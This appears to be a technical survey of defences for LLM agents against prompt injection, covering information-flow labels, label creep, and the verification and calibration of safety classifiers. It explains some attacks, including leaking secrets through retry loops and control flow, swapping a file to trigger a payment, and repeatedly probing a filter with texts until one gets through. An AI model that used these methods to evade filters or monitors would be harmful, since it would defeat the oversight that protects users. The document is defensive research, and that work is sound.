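*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system for agents that uses two models. The privileged model writes a program to carry out the user's request and never reads untrusted data directly. The quarantined model reads that data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels its values, and checks a policy before each sensitive tool call. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't add a step to the program, though it can still affect a value that the program uses.

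FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets one model work step by step. If a tool's result would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an email without reading it. When the model needs a fact from hidden text, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

Hiding data this way works for tasks that need the same steps whatever the data contain, such as "forward my latest email to my manager". It doesn't work for "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. Costa and colleagues use this distinction to explain why a secure agent can complete some tasks but not others.

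RTBAS tries to find out which parts of the conversation a tool call depends on, so that the call gets only the labels of those parts. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RTBAS as a screen that uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.

The guarantees differ too, since CaMeL has no theorem comparable to noninterference. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in it. First, the interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that a run takes, so the bank-balance trick works. Second, the loop that retries a failed program is ordinary Python outside the label tracking, so an attacker who can trigger retries and see which attempts the policy blocks can learn a secret one bit at a time.

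RTBAS has no bound on how many dependencies it misses. FIDES has a proof for its own fixed loop, but Garby and colleagues object that its privacy guarantee ignores data-dependent control flow. The guarantee covers private values that end up in something an outsider can see, but not what the outsider learns from the agent's choice of action. If an agent looks up a clinic's public web page only when the calendar shows an appointment there, the visit reveals the appointment. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that the guarantee is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. That may be true of injections that try to send out a document, but an analyst who claims that nothing about the calendar can leak needs a guarantee that also covers the choice of action.

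Researchers usually measure how these defences affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. With policies enforced, FIDES stopped all the attacks. With GPT-4o it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, and with o1 it completed 16 per cent more. With the policies switched off, hiding data reduced completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them.

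Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of RTBAS rather than task completion. They put unique names and numbers into prompts and kept the cases in which the model copied them into its output, where data had definitely flowed from prompt to output. Their own reimplementation of RTBAS detected 42 to 77 per cent of these flows, depending on the model, so a call that copies an untrusted value could lose its "untrusted" label. The original RTBAS might do better.

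### A proof for agents that write code

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can read a suspicious email in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, which keeps the main conversation trusted. When the model writes code, that code runs with the label of the conversation it came from.

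The noninterference proof covers every LLMbda program, including code that the model writes during a run. For privacy, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take two starting states that differ only in private data.
2. Define a simplified way of running the program. As soon as a step depends on private data, skip the rest of that step and return an empty value with a private label.
3. Show that the simplified run gives the same probabilities of public outcomes for both starting states, because it never uses the data in which they differ.
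4. Show that each public outcome is at least as likely in the simplified run as in the real one, since skipping steps can only remove reasons to stop.

The simplified run's probabilities add up to at most 100 per cent and are at least as high as those of both real runs, as the definition requires. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model.

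Another theorem is that relabelling untrusted data as trusted (endorsement) can't cause a leak of private data, because the rule for endorsement doesn't change the privacy label. The proof assumes that developers label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. It also treats the tools as part of the program, so it doesn't cover what a real bank or mail server does.

If a program fails after reading untrusted data, the error message is untrusted too, and so is any new program based on it. Randori, the agent that the researchers wrote in LLMbda, therefore tests and revises its program on an artificial copy of the bank account until the program works, and only then runs it on the real account.

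The table gives completed runs for the banking tasks without attacks. There were 16 tasks, and each agent tried each of them three times.

| Agent | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | – | 36 of 48 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | – | 31 of 48 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | – | 26 of 48 |

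With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies could easily be due to chance. Randori also enforced only some of CaMeL's policies.

Randori's model can endorse data in the programs it writes, which explains some of the extra completed tasks and also the attacks that succeeded. Of 1,296 runs under attack, the attack succeeded in two, both on a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and pay whatever it specifies. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack but also the legitimate version of the task. Labels can't distinguish the two because they differ only in whether the user would have approved of the payment.

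### Tools without labels

So far every tool has had a label, but a company that connects dozens of tools to an agent will seldom have labelled all of them. If the company treats the unlabelled tools as trusted, it loses the guarantee, but if it treats them as untrusted, the agent may stop working immediately.

APPA, the system of Kravchenko and colleagues, marks data from an unlabelled tool as "unknown" and lets the agent continue. If the help desk adds an unlabelled parcel-tracking tool, for example, the agent can read its results and reason about them. Issuing a refund requires trusted data, so when the agent tries to issue one, APPA calls a registered piece of code to assign a real label, up to a limit set in advance. If no such code exists or the code fails, APPA blocks the refund.

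Kravchenko and colleagues prove that assigning a label late never makes the conversation as a whole less restricted. They also prove that any action APPA allows would have been allowed if someone had labelled every tool from the start. The second result assumes that the registered code never assigns too lenient a label, so someone still has to check that code.

APPA also tries to deal with how labels accumulate. Once an agent has read an untrusted page, the conversation stays untrusted whatever the agent reads next. To avoid this, the agent can read the page in a temporary branch, which starts with the same conversation and label and returns only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. A malicious page can still cause the branch to return "low" for an urgent fault, so the value stays untrusted unless the company has decided to trust it.

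Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on a public set of attack tasks and on 20 office workflows of their own. None of the attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs, but those runs used only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 separate tasks would be. APPA completed between 64 and 91 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and test. On the office workflows, one of the models completed about 88 per cent of tasks with the full system, but 56.5 per cent without branches and 35 per cent without APPA's suggestions for resolving a block.

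APPA also did much better than FIDES on the office workflows, where FIDES completed between 36 and 46 per cent of tasks. But the APPA researchers wrote the FIDES policies for this test, and those policies left out several of the workflows' rules, such as exactly who may receive a document. On the public tasks, FIDES completed more than APPA with one of the three models. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about these policies.

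### Agents that write type-checked programs

Type-based agent control does part of the checking before the agent acts. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent acts by writing a program in Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows what effects it can have. The type checker examines each program before it runs. If the program fails the check, the model gets the error message and tries again.

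In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The type `Trusted Bib` enforces this in the same way as the help desk's `AcceptedReply`, since only the function that fetches an entry from DBLP can create a value of that type. The agent can sort and select entries freely, but if it tries to write an invented entry to the file, the type checker rejects the program. An agent can also start sub-agents, whose restrictions can be tighter than their parent's but not looser.

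Types alone can't determine where a web page's contents may go, because the program may choose the page while it runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore use LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a current label for each computation. The label rises whenever the computation reads something untrusted or private, and LIO blocks any action that doesn't accept the current label. LIO does this checking while the agent's code runs, after the code has been type-checked.

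Current models resisted all the standard attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks even without policies, so those attacks couldn't test whether the policies work. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case, in which a sub-agent that reads a planted instruction receives only that instruction and carries it out. Each of four models faced 735 such attempts, of which 114 to 310 per model succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced completed tasks by 33 to 44 per cent.

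Zhou and colleagues report that their system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. Garby and colleagues, who use another name for the system, cite a result in which it completed 8 of 21 tasks and CaMeL completed 7. The size of the advantage seems to depend on the version and the model.

### Label creep

All of these systems fail at some tasks for the same reason. They label a model's output according to everything in the prompt, whether or not the model used it, and the output carries that label into the next prompt. After a few steps, nearly everything is labeled untrusted and private, a problem called *label creep*. Harmless actions then need approval, and people who have to approve one after another may stop reading the requests.

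To measure it, Xu and colleagues looked at the *placeholders* in prompt templates, the slots that a program fills with a customer's question, a document or a setting. In prompts from open-source projects, 12 to 14 per cent of the placeholders had no visible effect on the output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request. These placeholders still pass on their labels. The researchers built a tool, Sightline, to identify them so that the software can leave those labels out.

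### What attention can and cannot show

Most language models are *transformers*, which process a text as a sequence of positions. At each layer, many units called *heads* move information from earlier positions to later ones. A head gives each earlier position a weight, and these weights are called attention. In an ordinary transformer, only the heads move information between positions.

Xu and colleagues use this to prove that if a head at position *t* gives weight *a* to position *s*, a small change at *s* changes the head's output by at most *a* × *c* times the size of the change, where *c* depends on the model's weights and the text. If no chain of attention leads from a placeholder to the output, a small change to the placeholder can't affect the output. But in practice every placeholder gets at least a little attention, so this result alone rarely justifies removing a label.

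Strong attention to a placeholder doesn't prove that the model used it. An attention head can attend to a position without adding anything to the result, or another head can cancel what it adds. For example, a prompt's separator line may receive strong attention without affecting the answer.

Weak attention to a word doesn't prove that the word had no effect on the output either, because a word's own content helps determine how much attention it gets. In the researchers' example, an attention head gives a placeholder a weight of about two billionths, so the placeholder seems irrelevant. If it held a different value, the weight would be close to 1 and the output would change. The bank-balance program presents the same difficulty, because explaining its result requires knowing what would have happened with other data.

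Other ways to measure influence also fail in predictable cases. One method calculates how much the output's probability changes when the placeholder changes very slightly. If the model gives its output a probability near 1, as it often does for short decisions such as "approve", this number is close to zero even if the placeholder determined the output. Another method removes the placeholder and checks whether the output changes. This fails if the same information appears elsewhere in the prompt, because the model can use the other copy.

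No attention pattern can therefore guarantee that a label is safe to drop. Sightline learns from examples which patterns usually occur when a placeholder affects the output. For each head, it records the average and peak attention from the output to the placeholder, and the placeholder's share of all attention to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this gives 3,456 numbers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines them into a score. A higher score means that the placeholder is more likely to have affected the output.

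### Choosing the threshold

Sightline keeps a placeholder's label if the score is above a threshold and drops it otherwise. To choose a threshold that misses at most 1 per cent of true flows, it uses *conformal prediction*, a method that turns any score into one with a known error rate:

1. Collect labelled model calls from many repository families. A family is a code repository together with its copies, so its prompts tend to resemble each other.
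2. From each family, randomly pick one *call site*, meaning a place in the code that calls a model, and then one placeholder that really did affect the output there.
3. Sort the scores of these placeholders. With *n* families and a permitted miss rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down.

With 1,000 families and *α* = 1 per cent, *k* is 10. If a placeholder picked in the same way from a new family is added, and that family is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then at most 10 in 1,001, or just under 1 per cent. With fewer than 99 families, *k* is zero and Sightline can't drop any labels at this miss rate.

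The argument holds even for a poor score, which gives the same miss rate but a very low threshold, so the tool removes few labels. Xu and colleagues found this when they calibrated seven rival methods in the same way.

### Results on 2,103 repository families

Using four open models, Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, from 2,103 repository families absent from the training data. Calibrated at 1 per cent, Sightline missed about 1 per cent of true flows and removed 43.9 to 65.6 per cent of the spurious ones, depending on the model. The best rival method for each model removed 22.4 to 37.7 per cent. When the calibration data came from a different collection, Sightline still removed 43.8 to 60.1 per cent.

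Of 1,000 placeholders, about 130 don't affect the output, and Sightline would drop the labels on 57 to 85 of those. It would also wrongly drop the labels on about nine of the 870 that do affect the output. Whether removing the unnecessary labels justifies these errors depends on what could happen when a label is missing.

The researchers had no records from running products, so a language model made up plausible values for the placeholders. Three other language models decided by majority which placeholders affected the output. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 200 cases, and all five judges agreed reasonably well. The 1 per cent therefore measures disagreement with these judges, which may differ from the rate at which real influence goes unnoticed.

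Sightline takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds to read one recorded call. It needs the model's attention weights, which companies with closed models don't reveal, but it can use the weights from an open model that processes the same recorded prompt and reply. When the researchers tested this by treating each open model in turn as closed, using another model's attention was about as accurate as using its own.

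They also tested Sightline on an agent under attack in AgentDojo, this time with a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent. It removed half of the label creep, and a policy that blocked untrusted actions still stopped all 34 actions that carried out an attack. This is encouraging, but 34 successes out of 34 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8 per cent, even if the cases were independent.

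### Misses in deployment and over several calls

The 1 per cent guarantee is an average over call sites, so it could still hold if one site lost an important label almost every time and most others never did. In a test on Qwen3-8B that allowed 5 per cent of true flows to be missed overall, Sightline missed 10.1 per cent in the fifth of cases where the model was most certain of its output. At a help desk, those cases could include decisions to grant refunds. Xu and colleagues show that setting a separate threshold for each level of certainty keeps every level within the limit.

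The guarantee also requires the deployment data to resemble the calibration data. A company that calibrates on short English questions and then opens its help desk to long Japanese documents no longer has evidence for the 1 per cent figure. Attackers are a harder case because they choose their text. One who finds wording that influences the model but gets a low score can use it every time. The researchers proved that weak attention can hide a real influence, so such wording is possible in principle, though they didn't look for any.

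Misses also add up when an agent makes several calls. Suppose an untrusted value passes through ten model calls, and each has a 1 per cent chance of dropping the label. The chance that at least one call drops it is at most 10 × 1 per cent, or 10 per cent, however the misses are related. If the misses are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. After 100 independent calls, it would be about 63 per cent.

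To keep the total for ten calls at 1 per cent, the company would have to calibrate each call at 0.1 per cent. That takes at least 999 families of labelled examples, and the lower threshold would remove fewer spurious labels. It makes more sense to drop labels only where a mistake is easy to correct, such as in a draft that the user will read. For refunds and emails to outsiders, the software can keep the join of the labels on everything in the prompt, although this leads to extra requests for approval.

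## What can be proved about a learned filter

Even if every path passes through a filter, the filter can give the wrong verdict. A trained classifier has no written rule from which to derive a transfer function, so an analyst has to compute with its weights or measure how often it is wrong.

Researchers call the first approach neural network verification. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual task as showing that, for every input *x* in a set *X*, a network's output Φ(*x*) lies outside a set *S* of unsafe outputs. For an image filter, *X* might contain every copy of an accepted photo in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker, and *S* might contain only the verdict "reject". A proof would then show that the filter would still accept the photo after a later stage made only such small changes to it.

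### Interval bound propagation

Many of the networks in this research alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Each step needs a transfer function that works on sets of numbers. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the condition for such a function to be sound, which in simplified notation is

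*f*(γ(*a*)) ⊆ γ(*f*♯(*a*)).

Here *a* is a fact, such as a list of intervals, and γ(*a*) is the set of all values that fit it. The real step is *f*, and its transfer function is *f*♯. The new fact, *f*♯(*a*), must cover every output that *f* can produce from the values in γ(*a*).

*Interval bound propagation* records one fact about each value in the network, an interval that contains it. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. ReLU turns the interval [*l*, *u*] into [max(*l*, 0), max(*u*, 0)].

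Take a tiny network whose inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ both lie in [0, 1]:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose *y* is a risk score, and the analyst wants to prove that it is at most 1.5. Both differences lie in [−1, 1], so *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie in [0, 1], and the analysis bounds *y* only to [0, 2], which doesn't prove the claim. The claim is still true, because *y* is the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂, which is never more than 1.

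The intervals don't record how *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on each other. Either can reach 1 only if the other is 0, but the analysis adds their upper bounds as if both could be reached at once. The help desk's impossible path, on which streaming followed a timeout, caused a false alarm for the same reason.

### Relational domains

A *relational domain* records how values depend on each other. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) bound each value by linear expressions in earlier values. Weighted sums are already linear, so only ReLU needs an approximation. If its input *t* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then ReLU(*t*) is at most *u*(*t* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), the line that joins the two ends of the graph. It is also at least *αt* for any slope *α* between 0 and 1.

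In the example, let *t* be *x*₁ − *x*₂. With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the upper bounds are *h*₁ ≤ (1 + *t*)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (1 − *t*)/2. Adding them cancels *t* and gives *y* ≤ 1, which proves the claim and is the best possible bound.

Several tools use another relational domain, the *zonotope*, in which values share named sources of variation. If two values depend on the same source in opposite ways, the source cancels when the analysis adds them.

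Linear bounds don't always succeed. In the same network, *h*₁ − *h*₂ always equals *t*. Suppose the analyst wants to prove only that *h*₁ − *h*₂ never exceeds *t* by more than 0.25. Using the upper bound for *h*₁ and the lower bound for *h*₂ gives

*h*₁ − *h*₂ − *t* ≤ 1/2 + (*α* − 1/2)*t*.

The slope *α* = 0 gives a bound of 1, reached at *t* = −1, while *α* = 1/2 gives a bound of 1/2 everywhere. Choosing the slope well therefore halves the bound, and modern tools search for good slopes automatically, but no slope lowers the bound to 0.25.

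### Branch and bound

The remaining error comes from not knowing whether *t* is positive. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *h*₁ = *t* and *h*₂ = 0. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = −*t*. In both cases, *h*₁ − *h*₂ − *t* is exactly 0.

| Method | Upper bound on *y* | Upper bound on *h*₁ − *h*₂ − *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Intervals, after splitting on which input is larger | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds | 1 | 0.5 |
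| Linear bounds, after splitting | 1 | 0 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0 |

With splitting, plain interval analysis can prove that *y* ≤ 1.5, as long as it keeps the new constraint. In the case *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, it must record that *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies in [0, 1]. If it instead computes the difference from the separate ranges of *x*₁ and *x*₂, it gets [−1, 1] and an upper bound of 2 on the score, as before.

*Branch and bound* automates this:

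1. Search for a counterexample, usually by changing the input step by step in the direction that makes the output worse.
2. If there isn't one, compute bounds. If they prove the property, this case is finished.
3. Otherwise, split the case in two and repeat the procedure on both halves.

A tool can split the problem into cases by the range of an input or by the sign of the number that enters a ReLU. The property holds once the tool has proved it in every case. Halving both input ranges in the example gives four boxes, and the tool can use intervals to prove *y* ≤ 1 in all of them. With 30 inputs, halving each range gives over a billion boxes, so splitting on inputs suits networks with only a few inputs.

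Once the sign of the input to every ReLU is known, the network is linear and a tool can compute exact bounds. Branch and bound can therefore settle any such question about a ReLU network in principle, but with 300 ReLUs there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning they sometimes return "unknown".

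### What the 2026 competition solved

An annual competition measures how well these methods work. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property of its outputs for a given set of inputs, and a time limit. A tool solved a case by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

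The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 cases (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so it proved the property in 59 per cent of all cases. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples and computed linear bounds but did not use branch and bound, proved the property in only 544 cases. It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of branch and bound may not explain the whole difference.

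| Network's task | Size | Inputs covered in each case | Solved by the winner | Of which proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 parameters | ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 parameters | a box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| Recognise objects from a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | tiny movements, such as 0.01 mm | 99 of 100 | 93 |
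| Classify photos (VGGNet16) | 138 million parameters | changes to one pixel, several or all of them | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Classify small images, hard cases | seven-layer networks | each pixel value shifts by up to 1, 2 or 8 out of 255 | 38 of 60 | 27 |
| Classify small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | each pixel value shifts by up to 1 out of 255 | 123 of 200 | 123 |

The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a case is. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign for all the permitted inputs, the tool doesn't need to split on it. Even a huge network can therefore be manageable if the permitted inputs vary little. One benchmark in the competition rewrites networks so that they compute the same outputs but have more ReLUs with an uncertain sign, which makes the same property harder to prove.

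The transformer results matter most for language-model products, because current language models and many safety classifiers are transformers. The benchmark's designers had shrunk the two transformers to two and three layers and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used safety classifier, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the benchmark networks. The winner's 62 per cent success rate isn't typical either, because the designers had removed images that a simpler method could already verify.

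Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This may be a real advance, but the designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "holds" every time could get the same score. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The label "verified" can also mean different things. One entrant, SobolBox, reported that a property held based on sampling the outputs and searching for their extremes, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof for each positive answer. A company could then check the proof with a separate program instead of trusting the verifier.

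### A verified text classifier

The sentence benchmark, safeNLP, comes closest to a help desk's filter. Its networks recognise sentences from two safety-related datasets, one about people asking whether they are talking to a machine and one about medical questions. The designers built the cases as follows:

1. Take a sentence that the classifier should recognise.
2. Generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
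3. Use a separate model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a vector, which the classifier receives as 30 numbers.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
5. Ask the verifier to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box.

The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that might not correspond to any sentence, so the classifier could fail the test even if it works on every real variant.

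A proof can also mislead because a customer may word a question in a way that nobody generated, and the vector for that wording may lie outside the box. The proof also covers only the small network with 128 hidden units, because the verifier doesn't analyze Sentence-BERT. If the help desk used this filter, the analyst could treat the small network as verified on the box, but would still have to assume that the vectors for real questions fall inside the box.

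### Meaning, harm and the size of the network

Most of the image proofs cover only small changes to one input. Like filter invariance, such a proof doesn't show that the verdict is right. It also applies only to that input, so each new photo needs its own proof.

For text, the size of a numerical change is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the single word "not" can reverse an instruction, while translating it into Japanese can change every character and keep the meaning. A *Lipschitz bound* limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, but it doesn't solve this problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such bounds measure distances between the vectors that represent words, not differences between the texts. The bounds also become looser with each layer, and enforcing them prevents the sharply focused attention that a transformer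 needs for some tasks.

Trying every text isn't possible either. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only feed texts to the model and read the answers may have to try them all. Verification becomes manageable only if the set of texts has a compact description, such as "an eight-digit order number followed by one of these 20 phrases".

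Defining the set *S* of unsafe outputs is an even bigger problem. Engineers can write down which turns are wrong in which positions for aircraft advice, but for a text filter, someone would have to define "harmful" as a mathematical property of texts. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, observe that "there is no agreed formal definition of LLM safety" and that, in practice, whatever the deployed classifier flags counts as unsafe. If harm is defined by the classifier's own verdict, the claim that the classifier catches all harm is true by definition and therefore uninformative.

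A second model can apply a written policy and serve as the standard for the filter, but its verdicts are also uncertain. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano as the judge, and it agreed with the human labels on 92 per cent of items in one dataset and 93 per cent in the other. A proof that a filter matches this judge would therefore not show that it always matches human judgement.

A network's size affects both how long verification takes and how precise it is. Before choosing the hard image cases in the table, their designer ran the winning tool on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, which would take almost 35 days run one after another. For one combination of image type and change, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent.

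### Training for proofs and narrower claims

Networks become easier to verify if developers train them for it. During training, developers can compute the bounds for each example and penalise the network when the bounds are loose or include a wrong answer. The network then learns weights for which even a fast analysis works well. The designer of the hard image cases trained the six networks with such a method, and the table shows four of them. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proved that no permitted change alters the result.

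| Images | Permitted change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 out of 255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 out of 255 | wider | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 out of 255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Training a network for larger changes makes it much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the network trained for changes of 8 got 57 per cent right, against 84 per cent for the one trained for changes of 2. A company might reasonably prefer a more accurate filter without proofs. The wider network may be no less robust despite its lower certified accuracy, because its additional timeouts could account for the whole difference.

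The other main response to these limits is to prove a narrower property. One benchmark checks small networks that certify the safety of control systems with two to six measurements. It covers every state within set limits, not just those near one example. The winner solved all 12 cases. The help desk might also use a small network, one that rates a refund's fraud risk from five numbers, including the amount. An analyst could try to prove *monotonicity*, which here means that raising the amount never lowers the risk score. The proof wouldn't show that the network detects fraud, but it would rule out one absurd kind of mistake. The competition includes monotonicity properties for other networks.

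Written rules can also guarantee properties that the classifier can't. Suppose the filter accepts a reply only if the classifier accepts it and a rule finds no card number in it. Then no accepted reply contains a card number in a format the rule recognises, whatever the classifier does. The analyst can assume the classifier may return anything, as in the havoc assumption, and prove the property from the rule alone.

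### Calibrating a filter

If no written rule captures the harm, the company can measure how often the filter misses it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) does this for a robot that plans with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The filter uses the network's internal summary of the camera image, called a *latent*, to give each planned action a danger score. If the score reaches a threshold, the filter blocks the action and a backup policy takes over.

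The threshold comes from the same conformal method that Sightline uses to drop labels, applied to the scores of dangerous actions held out of training. This threshold keeps the probability of accepting a new dangerous action at or below a chosen limit. For a help desk with 499 harmful test replies and a limit of 1 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

Mootz and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any classifier, even a poor one. If a classifier assigns scores at random, safe and dangerous actions get the same spread of scores. A threshold that meets the bound by letting through only 1 per cent of dangerous actions then also refuses about 99 per cent of safe ones.

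The proof has several conditions:

- The developers must fix the classifier before they see the calibration examples.
- As with Sightline, the new case must resemble the calibration cases, and a miss rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99 of them.
- For the robot to stay safe, the backup policy must itself be safe. For the help desk, the equivalent is a fixed refusal that can't do any harm.

The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 499 independent examples and the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, the true miss rate of a particular filter will be between about 0.3 and 2 per cent in 95 per cent of cases. A company that needs more certainty about its filter has to collect more examples or choose a lower threshold.

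A 1 per cent miss rate means that the filter accepts 1 per cent of harmful replies, not that 1 per cent of accepted replies are harmful. If one reply in 200 is harmful before filtering, about one reply in 20,000 is both harmful and accepted. If an attack raises the harmful share to 20 per cent, the figure rises to one in 500, even though the filter's miss rate hasn't changed.

### What the filter can't see

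Better training reduces unnecessary refusals only if the filter receives the information it needs. To measure this, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian group similar latents and actions into cells. Suppose one cell contains 80 safe actions and another 20 safe actions and one dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole second cell to catch the dangerous action, so it also refuses 20 per cent of all the safe actions. The researchers call this share the *overlap*, and prove that no such filter can refuse fewer safe actions without accepting a dangerous one from the data.

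A real classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap indicates the latent's quality but does not set a strict limit on every filter. The researchers compared three designs on a visual navigation task. In the first, a classifier read the unchanged world model's latent. In the second, the safety labels helped train the world model. The third used a separate encoder, a network that produces its own latent, trained only on the safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

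If the latent leaves out something essential, no filter that reads only the latent can compensate. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this with a simple system that has two coordinates and an encoder that keeps only the first. In one run, both coordinates start at zero and the system stays safe. In another, the hidden coordinate starts slightly above zero and grows exponentially, making the system increasingly unsafe. The filter receives the same numbers in both runs. The model also predicts these numbers perfectly, so checking its predictions for errors doesn't reveal the problem.

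Calibration can't separate the two runs either. It could only make the filter reject both. The failure requires a coordinate that the filter can't observe, that keeps growing, and that increases the danger without limit as it grows. If the hidden part shrinks on its own, a proof about the latent can carry over to the real system with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for errors in the model and for how much safety can differ between states that the filter can't distinguish.

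Text filters can have the same weakness. If an encoder gives almost the same vector to "unplug it before opening" and "open it before unplugging", a classifier that takes those vectors as input can't reliably distinguish the two instructions. It is worth checking whether the encoder preserves the distinction before collecting more training data for the classifier.

### New kinds of traffic and attackers

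As with Sightline, a calibrated bound no longer applies once the data change. Sandoval and Topcu simulated such a change by adding harmful categories to Llama-Guard-3's traffic. They had kept these categories out of their own system's training. Harmful items got past the classifier at rates of 10.5 to 40.9 per cent, depending on the category.

The change may not show in the number of texts the filter blocks, because the harmful texts it misses look like ordinary accepted traffic. Sandoval and Topcu therefore train a small statistical model on the classifier's internal state to estimate when its verdict is wrong. Their system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. It caught between 29 and 81 per cent of the harmful items the classifiers had missed, but in some tests it also raised the share of harmless items blocked by up to 7 percentage points.

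The same estimates can trigger an alarm when errors become more common. In the tests, the monitor detected all ten new harmful categories as their share of the traffic rose steadily from zero. In the median run, the share had reached 11.5 per cent when the alarm was raised. At the experiment's traffic rate, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived by then. Monitoring can therefore limit how long a broken bound goes unnoticed, but it doesn't restore the bound for items that have already passed.

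Attackers choose which harmful texts to send rather than sampling them at random. If they try different texts and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, they have about an even chance of success within 69 attempts. Once they find a text that works, they can keep sending it. They can also learn from each refusal and so succeed sooner than they would by guessing at random. The categories that Sandoval and Topcu added didn't include attacks adapted in this way, so their results don't show how the monitor would do against an attacker who learns from refusals.

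A proof covers every input in the set it was proved for, including the worst one an attacker could choose, but that set is usually small. Although a calibrated bound holds only on average, it can cover all of a product's usual traffic.

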